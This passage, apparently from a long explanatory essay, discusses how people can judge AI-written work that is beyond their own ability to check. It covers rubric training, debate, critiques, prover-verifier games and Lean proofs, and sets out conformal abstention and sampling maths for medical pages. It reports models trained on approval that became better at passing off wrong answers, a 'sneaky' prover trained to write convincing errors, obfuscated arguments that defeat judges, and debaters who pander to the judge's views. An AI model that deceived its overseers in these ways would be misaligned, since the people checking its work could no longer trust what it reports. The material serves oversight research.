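Training almost certainly made the writing better by these readers' standards, even though there were only 38 judgments. If readers had no real preference, a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur about once in 800 trials, and 19 to 1 much more rarely. The main weakness is that the readers were comparing the trained model with its untrained version, which often tried to squeeze the whole paper into the introduction. Beating that version is much easier than matching an expert, and none of the judgments compared the model's text with a human's.

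The claim that the model is near human level therefore depends on the rubric scores, which are partly circular. The researchers revised the rubrics until human text won, then trained the model to score well on them. The other leading models weren't trained this way, so the comparison of stories favours Meta's model. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics are "still potentially biased towards our model". Using GPT-5.6 for the final scores ensures that the model hasn't merely learned to please one judge, but it doesn't make the criteria independent of the model's training.

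The rubrics may also end up rewarding text for seeming human instead of for being well written. Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model could tell human from machine text almost perfectly but was mediocre at comparing texts of the same origin. RL-XAR's repeated rounds may reduce this risk as the model's text loses its obvious signs of machine origin. The readers' preferences suggest that the rubrics capture at least some of what makes writing good.

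The results for Wikipedia articles are the clearest evidence that the problem isn't solved. After the same kind of training, the model scored 4.0, far below leading models that hadn't been trained on the rubrics. The researchers partly attribute this to the limits of the Qwen judge that supplied the rewards. If they are right, a stronger judge might fix it, but the method would then depend on having a strong enough judge for each kind of writing.

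When the work appeared, Novaknown found no test of it by anyone outside Meta. The technical report by Li and colleagues, including Weston, followed on 30 October. Its abstract describes the method as a way to improve models' writing and doesn't repeat the claim that the problem is solved. In a convincing test, outside experts would compare the model's text with expert originals without knowing which was which, for several kinds of writing, and count the bad outputs as well as the model's wins.

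If the charity's nurses usually leave some warning out of their pages, rubrics revised to favour those pages will stop penalising the omission. The charity should have doctors check the pages before using them as the standard.

### Where expert time is worth most

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from model judges:

| Method | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|
| Reasoning judges | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1; the researchers read about 100 answers |
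| MetaRubric | GPT-5.5; on PubMedQA, experts' labels |
| Rubric Dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RL-XAR | GPT-5.6, and 38 blind human judgments |

In the more successful methods, the researchers kept a measure of quality out of the reward so that they could see when the score stopped reflecting quality. But one such measure, gpt-oss-120b, failed completely. The charity can use a different company's model for frequent checks, provided that doctors also read the pages periodically.

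The reward also has to penalise defects. MetaRubric limits the score of a page with unsupported claims, and RL-XAR's revised rubrics no longer penalise omissions. Both changes counteract the tendency of ordinary rubrics to reward each additional item.

Finally, experts have to keep judging the model's work, because each version makes different mistakes. The detail of their feedback may matter as much as its frequency. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to design benchmarks that would be hard for other agents but still valid. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed alone. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when the person had supplied detailed instructions and sources. These were single runs with ten tasks each,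 and designing a benchmark is not the same as repairing a reward. But they suggest that the charity would learn more from a doctor who explains why a page would mislead a patient than from one who only marks it as bad.

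## Judging work that is beyond the judge's own ability

A doctor can explain why a page would mislead a patient only if she notices the problem. She usually will if the page is about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. But suppose a woman with failing kidneys takes eleven drugs and asks a model whether they are safe together. The model's answer might rest on dozens of studies and several calculations, and a doctor with five minutes could not have written it and cannot tell whether it is right. A better rubric or a stronger judge model doesn't solve this, because someone still has to know whether the grader's verdicts are correct.

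*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a person or a weaker model judge work they couldn't have produced or checked unaided. Each method replaces the question of whether the work is good with easier questions the judge can answer.

### Splitting the task into parts

Eleven drugs form 55 pairs. A pharmacist who can't say whether the whole list is safe can look up any one pair in a minute or two. So the charity could have the model write a verdict on every pair, have pharmacists check the verdicts, and then judge the page on whether it reports the checked verdicts accurately.

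*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied this idea, *decomposition*, to summaries of whole books. The model first learned to summarise short passages, and people judged the results. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A person could judge a higher-level summary by reading the summaries it was based on instead of the book. The researchers decided in advance how to split the task. A more general proposal, iterated amplification, lets the splitting vary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes amplification as building a training signal for a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. Stuhlmüller's plan for advice on eye surgery was similar.

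Decomposition assumes that if the parts are right, the whole is right. One difficulty is that small error rates add up. If the model is right about each pair 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all 55 verdicts are right only 58% of the time. The pharmacist's checks reduce the number of errors, but the pharmacist has to be very reliable too.

Some faults can't be found by checking each part separately, which is a more serious difficulty. Taking ibuprofen with a diuretic and a common type of blood-pressure drug is harder on the kidneys than taking any two of them, so a page could be right about every pair and still miss the main danger. Similarly, a summary of a book's second chapter might leave out a detail that becomes important in the last chapter. The person who judges that summary has no reason to object, and the people who judge the later ones never see the detail. A report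 made up of good paragraphs can also be tedious, because much of what makes writing good, such as its order, proportions and tone, is a property of the whole.

### Critiques for human reviewers

A model can also help by pointing out possible flaws. This method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. For the woman with eleven drugs, a second model might write, "The page recommends the usual dose of this antibiotic, but the manufacturer advises a lower dose for kidney function as poor as hers." The doctor may never have thought of this, but she can check it quickly.

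*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early test in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model than when they worked unassisted. According to *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), one group of researchers trained such critics in 2022 on critiques written by people, and another did so in 2024 using errors that people had deliberately inserted. Because the inserted errors are known, the trainer can check whether the critic finds them. But people can insert only errors they can think of, and a strong model may make others.

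The critic can be weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model solved 71.67% of 60 problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a weak one solved 40%. When the strong model revised its answers using the weak model's critiques, its score rose to 75%. That is only two more problems, so the result is encouraging at best. The study also found that poor critiques reduced the benefit.

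The biggest weakness of critiques is that finding no errors proves little. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that a mathematician wrote with AI help. GPT-6 Pro drafted it, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and then OSVerify, a checking tool built by the paper's authors, found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The authors had an interest in choosing cases that favour their tool, but a user who relied on those three reviews would still have accepted a broken proof.

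A critic can also raise objections that sound good but are wrong, and the reviewer may be unable to tell. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having a person judge a critique of the critique. In its experiments with people judging other people's work, this worked better than direct assessment for similar effort. The paper describes the results as promising when people judged AI work on tasks where the AI did better than an average person. The hope is that each further critique is easier to judge. This seems likely when the dispute narrows to a fact, such as a kidney threshold, but less likely for matters of taste. If one model criticizes a page as cold and another replies that it is calm, the doctor still has to rely on her own reaction.

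### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. One might argue that a woman's eleven drugs are safe to take together, and the other that they aren't. Each can attack the other's evidence, and after a few turns the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner. The method assumes that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so the debater with the better case tends to win even if the judge couldn't have worked out the answer alone.

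Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. In two 2022 studies cited in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later experiments with human and model judges were more favourable to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Part of debate's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from how badly a dishonest consultant misleads the judge.

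It is also important to know what the judge believed beforehand, since a judge who already knew the answer will look accurate after any debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) took this into account. Debate helped people to correct their judgments, and those with less confidence at the start benefited more. For weaker models as judges, the results were mixed:

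| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Chance of so large a difference if debate had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 6.8% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 and the improvement for GPT-5.2 could each be due to chance. This uncertainty matters for training, where a model would have to judge hundreds of thousands of debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of using debate to produce training rewards. But it cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which debate worked best at any given gap in skill, but every method worked less well as the system being overseen grew stronger.

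### An error that nobody can find

In theory, debate is vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, and a better judge wouldn't fix this. Suppose the debater who says the drugs are safe supports this with 20 claims, one of which is false. The opponent should point to the false claim so that the judge can check it. But the debater can choose the claims so that neither side has enough computing power to find the false one. The opponent then knows that the argument is wrong somewhere but can't say where, and any single claim the judge checks is 95% likely to be true.

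*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy that doesn't require the opponent to find the error. One model, the prover, still splits the question into *q* smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. If the estimator believes that one of 20 claims is false but can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 1 − 1/*q*, or 95%. These estimates imply one expected error, which is enough to show that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. If the prover then breaks down one of the claims in the same evasive way, the estimator's probability will be off by at most 1/*q*², or 0.25%. Both models receive rewards in every round, so the estimator has a reason to give accurate probabilities.

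This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this condition mathematically. It also describes an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, that works for debaters with limited computing power but solves a narrower class of problems. An honest argument that depends entirely on one delicate step would not be stable, and some sound medical reasoning probably has that form.

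These theories assume that the question has a correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had models debate questions where neither the judge nor the debaters had access to one. The researchers recorded each model's opinions before the debates and gave the judge a persona with its own views. When models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that matched the judge's persona rather than their own earlier opinions. When they took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier opinions, but in direct comparisons their arguments for the opposite side scored higher on quality, particularly clarity and relevance.

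If the charity held a debate on whether a page should warn patients bluntly or gently, the result might therefore depend on the judge's known preferences and on who spoke last. Alternating the speaking order would address the second problem. The debate could still raise considerations the doctors hadn't thought of, but winning it would be little evidence that a side was right.

### Solutions written to be checked

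A strong model can also learn to write its work so that a weaker judge can follow it. For example, a nurse who can't evaluate a specialist's unsupported claim that a dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys can check a short calculation that shows the patient's weight, the blood result and the formula.

Rewarding work that looks convincing would be risky, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on people's approval became better at passing off wrong answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tackles this by training a deceiver on purpose:

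1. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should give a correct solution, and in the "sneaky" role, a wrong one that looks right.
2. A verifier model scores how convincing each solution is, and learns to give correct solutions higher scores.
3. The prover earns more for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't. Among those that suit its role, it earns more for the ones the verifier finds more convincing.
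4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover keeps giving the verifier the most misleading errors it can produce. The goal is a helpful prover that always writes correct and convincing solutions, and a verifier that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool.

The last condition is a limitation, because a stronger model from another family might still fool the verifier. The method also needs training problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell which solutions were correct. It can therefore teach a model to set out a dosage calculation but not to write a wise letter. Even with the dosage, the nurse can confirm the arithmetic and still not know whether the formula suits the patient. The paper says that checkability may not capture everything people want from readable work.

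Training a prover to write checkable solutions leaves it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, as Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose training one model only to be correct, then training a separate translator to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers. In theory, the training game rewards translations that are both checkable and faithful to the original. A faithful translation of a wrong solution would still be wrong, but its error should be easier to see.

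### Formal proof

Formal proof combines the strengths of these methods and avoids most of their weaknesses. It splits an argument into steps so small that a short program can check each one. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the program's results, and it makes so few mistakes that errors don't build up, even over a very long proof. The program works even though it contains far less mathematics than the proof's author knows.

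Without such a check, research-level mathematics is about as hard to judge as the advice on eleven drugs. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, the company released far more mathematics than experts could quickly review.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that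 about 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the results without such proofs could contain problems, and promised to fix them quickly.

The warning proved correct within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, among other changes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

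Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Consistent with this view, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

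### Whether Lean checked the intended claim

A Lean proof establishes that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms. Someone still has to compare that theorem with the one in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection, a manuscript about a geometric object that must be two-dimensional. The Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges, so the Lean proof is valid but proves a different statement from the manuscript's.

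Such mismatches are common even when people are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand, reviewed the translations, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The result also favours critiques, since the mathematicians could confirm each problem once they knew where to look.

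Models are far from reliable at judging whether a formal statement matches an informal one. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of such statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six models whether each pair matched. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while answering "mismatch" every time would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about, so Sol's score partly measures its agreement with another model from the same company. The researchers found pairs by searching the projects' histories for likely errors, so the 56% share of mismatches is not an estimate of how often Lean projects go wrong.

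Lean may also verify a theorem without verifying the argument that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the theorem holds but show that the Lean proof differs from the written one. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and it is proved by a different argument.

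A simpler example shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

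Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they want it to go through ordinary peer review because the Lean code doesn't establish the stronger version of the lemma. This matters mainly to mathematicians who want to reuse that version.

### Whether the theorem is worth reading

A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one had a Lean proof. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with them itself. But the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release began a new era for the subject.

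In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for lasting value differently, by searching 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and constructions that others might reuse. Xie leaves their validity and novelty for later study. It could take years to learn which ones other mathematicians find useful.

The quality of the explanations varies too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

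The Lean proofs show a related weakness. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's repository and compared them with mathlib, a large library that people wrote and reviewed. A good intermediate claim usually shortens a proof, because the author proves it once and uses it several times. In OpenAI's repository, intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs longer, compared with 13% in mathlib. The figures suggest that a model can satisfy the checker without organising an argument well, although mathlib is unusually polished, and a formal proof can be clumsy while the accompanying manuscript is clear.

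The mathematician writing in Information Age also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is hard to interpret without a Lean proof of the intended statement, because the result may be false or the proof may be beyond the weaker model's ability.

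## Checking finished work before it is used

Even when doctors can judge a page, the charity has to decide which pages they will read before patients do. Choosing the better of two pages might take five minutes, but a careful search for serious faults takes longer. At 15 minutes a page, reading all 10,000 pages would take 2,500 hours a month. That is the work of about 16 full-time doctors, so the model would save them little time. The charity could instead have doctors read a random sample, send out only the pages a grader passes, or let the model refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

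Reading every page wouldn't catch every fault either. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed model-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Without assistance, they spent 11.4 minutes on each review and noticed only 50.4% of the important omissions. If 2% of pages had a serious fault and the charity's doctors also missed half of these faults, patients would still receive 100 faulty pages a month. The doctors might do better than this, because an omission from a long record is probably harder to spot than a recommendation of naproxen.

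### Reading a sample

A random sample shows how common faults are, but it doesn't repair the pages that nobody reads. If a share *p* of all pages has a serious fault, a sample of *n* pages contains no faulty ones with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fault rate of *p* would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time, a clean sample supports a fault rate below *p* with 95% confidence. Sixty clean pages, which take 15 hours to read, support a rate below about 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ is 0.046. That could still mean almost 500 faulty pages a month. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 clean pages, or about 75 hours of reading, and a rate below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 pages and 750 hours.

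These figures hold only if the sample has no faulty pages. If the doctors find one among the 299, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. A fairly good model will often fail the test, since one with a true fault rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean pages. The charity might then adjust the prompt and draw new samples until one comes back clean. But if the true rate stayed at 1% despite the adjustments, the charity would still have a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample in ten attempts.

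The inference also fails if the questions or the model change. Suppose the doctors read their sample in January, and in February a news story about a weight-loss drug prompts 1,000 questions of a kind that was rare in the sample. The January sample provides little evidence about the answers to those questions, or about any new answers if the supplier has since replaced the model. Even when nothing changes, a sample with no faults can hide a high fault rate in a subgroup. If 2% of questions concern children, a sample of 299 contains about six of them, and finding no faults in six answers is compatible with a fault rate of up to 39% in that group.

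Finally, the reviewers may miss faults. If they find each serious fault only half the time, finding none in 299 pages rules out only rates above about 2%. To support the 1% limit, the charity would need 598 pages in which reviewers found no serious faults, which is about 150 hours of reading. It could estimate how often its doctors miss faults by adding some pages with known faults to those they review.

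### Letting the model abstain

A grader can choose which pages to send, but generating drafts until one passes doesn't make the passing page any more likely to be good. If the charity gives rejected pages to a doctor instead of trying again, it can make the grader as strict as it likes, though a stricter grader means more work for doctors. This is called *abstention*, and it requires a score for how much to trust each page.

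A score for a model's confidence might be the probability the model gave to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, or the agreement between several of its answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how widely they are spread across the groups. If six of a model's ten answers forbid ibuprofen and four allow it, the model is less certain by this measure than one whose ten answers all forbid it, however they are worded. Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake in all ten.

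These scores are often too high to take literally. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4-turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and how confident it was. Its stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Having the model imitate several annotators and using their level of agreement as the score reduced the gap to about 10 points. So the charity can't send out every page just because its stated confidence is above 99%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) points out that safe abstention requires controlling the error rate among the accepted answers, in addition to ranking answers by uncertainty.

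### Conformal methods

*Conformal* methods provide this control by using labelled cases to choose the threshold. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, developed a version for deciding which of a model's outputs to use without further review, and tested it on question answering and radiology reports. The charity could apply it like this:

1. Doctors label a random set of the model's pages as acceptable or unacceptable.
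2. The charity trains a small model on some of these pages to predict the doctors' labels, and sets the others aside for calibration.
3. The small model scores the calibration pages and all of the month's new pages.
4. A program finds the lowest threshold that satisfies the inequality below.
5. The charity sends out the new pages that reach the threshold and gives the others to doctors.

The inequality is

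(*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1) × *m*/*k* ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of calibration pages and *b* the number of unacceptable ones that reach the threshold. Of the *m* new pages, *k* reach it, and *α* is the share of unacceptable pages that the charity will tolerate among those it sends.

Suppose the charity has 1,000 calibration pages and 10,000 new ones, and sets *α* at 1%. At one threshold, 6,000 new pages and five unacceptable calibration pages pass. At that rate, about 50 unacceptable new pages would pass, which is 0.8% of the 6,000. Adding one to both the five and the 1,000, to allow for luck, raises the estimate to just under 1%, so the charity can send the 6,000 pages. If a sixth unacceptable calibration page had passed, the estimate would be about 1.2% and the charity would have to raise the threshold. The doctors would spend 250 hours labelling the calibration pages and 1,000 hours on the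 4,000 new pages that failed.

Gui and colleagues prove that the expected share of unacceptable outputs among the accepted ones is at most *α*. This is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the share in a particular month could be 2%. The proof requires the calibration cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. Random draws from the same stream of questions, answered by the same model, satisfy this. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the charity will then be able to accept few pages or none.

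Jung and colleagues guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the error rate among cases accepted at the particular threshold chosen is no higher than *α*. Their procedure starts with a very strict threshold, calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the labelled cases that pass, and loosens the threshold step by step until the limit would exceed *α*. When there are no errors, the upper limit is calculated in the same way as for the doctors' random sample. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the charity would again need 299 error-free pages, but they would also all have to reach the threshold. If 60% of pages did, the doctors would have to label about 500.

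### Results with language models

The guarantees are reliable when their conditions are met. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people when comparing summaries, and allowed a 10% chance of falling short. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, their method met the target 90.8% of the time and accepted 55.7% of the comparisons. When they relied on GPT-4's own confidence instead, they accepted 89.6% of the comparisons but met the target only 42.0% of the time. *SCOPE* (2026) similarly bounds a judge model's errors on the comparisons it accepts.

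With weak models, people still have to do much of the work, even when the target is loose. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) set a limit of 15% wrong answers for two small models. On medical multiple-choice questions, the models kept 58.7% of their answers, and 13.8% of those were wrong. On questions about a passage of text, they kept 46.2%, and 14.3% of those were wrong. At the medical rates, the charity would send out 5,870 pages, about 810 of them wrong, and doctors would still spend over 1,000 hours on the rest. A stronger model should do much better. The paper's guarantee is also weaker than the two above, because it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

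Flagging doubtful sentences for review wastes less work than rejecting the whole document. Bedi and colleagues flag sentences in medical summaries that the source may not support. They aimed to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of summaries, and did so in 5.7% to 12.8% across five kinds of document. The method flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. Rejecting whole summaries under the same limit would have discarded 28% to 84% of the summaries.

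Omissions were harder to detect. To limit the share that was missed, the method had to highlight 62% to 72% of the sentences in the longer source documents, so a clinician would still have to read most of the text. In the experiment with three clinicians, highlighting raised the share of omissions detected by either the clinician or the software from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in time. But in an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without highlighting, so it isn't clear that highlighting improved patients' records.

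Software can also delete doubtful claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) split answers into single claims and removed those with low scores. At strict settings, many answers were left with little or no content, and an empty answer counts as factually correct. On the warfarin page, this method might delete a correct but low-scoring description of bleeding and leave the patient with less information than he needs.

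Chen and colleagues also broke the guarantee by calibrating on claims from GPT-4 and then filtering a different model's answers. Accuracy could then fall below the promised level, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had the same effect. Including enough false claims in the calibration set restored the accuracy but left many more answers empty. The charity would therefore need new labels whenever it changed the model, and probably whenever patients' questions changed much. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that conformal text generation is still limited to narrow kinds of output.

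### Which property the guarantee covers

All these guarantees cover only what the label measures. If doctors label pages only for dangerous advice, the charity can limit the share of dangerous pages it sends, but every page it sends could still be confusing. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticizes some methods for counting an answer as correct if it meets a looser test, such as being admissible, because they can then accept incomplete or misleading answers.

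The charity could ask its doctors a broader question, such as whether they would let the page go to the patient. That would cover more of what matters, but a guarantee based on the answers would cover only whether doctors approve the page, and they may overlook faults. It would also treat a barely acceptable page and an excellent one alike.

Many researchers save money by having a strong model supply the labels. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5, then tested the resulting thresholds against the judgments of two clinicians. The thresholds still caught 88% of the unsupported sentences that the clinicians identified. For omissions from consultation notes, the loss was 6.7% by one clinician's standard and 21.0% by the other's. The second figure exceeds the 15% limit, but both are rough because there were only 15 notes. In another test, the researchers added label errors that matched the scoring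 model's mistakes. In one set of hospital records, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence left unflagged then rose to 27%, also above the 15% limit. Having doctors label the calibration pages themselves is probably the safest use of their time.

### The cost of review

All these methods leave work for people, and that work grows with the amount of output. Software companies were the first to face this problem. Their programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues can inspect before merging into the shared code.

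He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers' more conservative estimate attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to the use of AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, and much of the checking moved to software:

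| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that got no written comment roughly quadrupled.

Common measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but a merge rate is hard to interpret when reviewers approve more changes without comment. Both measures also miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, and the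 data don't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had helped write it. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, though He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

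*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to track what came of the extra code written with AI tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of these tools, including agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

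Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human stages, such as review, that AI has not sped up as much. In their model, the output of one stage and the human effort at the next are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For the charity, if drafts *D* and review *R* counted equally and both started at 1, that elasticity would give an output of

(½*D*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3).

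Without more review, raising *D* to 2.8 would increase output by 24%, and unlimited drafts would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, and the study does not directly measure software quality. The additional code may also have been less worth releasing in the first place.

Two working papers discussed in the Straits Times column *How can we tell good AI from bad?* examine what happens when work is produced faster than it can be checked. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu are most worried about tasks that are easy to automate but hard to verify, which they call the "runaway risk zone". Faulty but plausible work could pile up there faster than anyone can sort it. According to the column, poor products often drive out good ones in markets where buyers can't judge quality, and reviews, trusted brands and the threat of lawsuits only partly solve the problem.

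The economist Joshua Gans compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. AI companies have mostly tried to make all the planks sturdier, but knowing in advance which ones wobble would also help. The charity could use a confidence score to find the pages most likely to be faulty. Suppose that 200 of its 10,000 pages have serious faults, and that 160 of those are among the 1,000 lowest-scoring pages. The doctors could read those 1,000 pages in 250 hours and, if they missed nothing, would fix 160 faulty pages. If they read 1,000 pages at random instead, they would fix about 20. They should still read some of the other 9,000 at random, because otherwise the charity wouldn't find out if the score stopped working.

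## How good the work is in practice: code, professional documents, prose and research

Experts have judged model output in code, professional documents, prose and research, and their verdicts only partly support the idea that models do their best work where a check exists. If that were so, models would be better at code, where a program can run tests, than at the other three. But some of the tests for code turned out to be poor, and some work that has no exact check has improved quickly.

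### Faults in the coding tests

Companies have widely used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to measure models' coding ability since OpenAI published it in August 2024. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix, then changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else.

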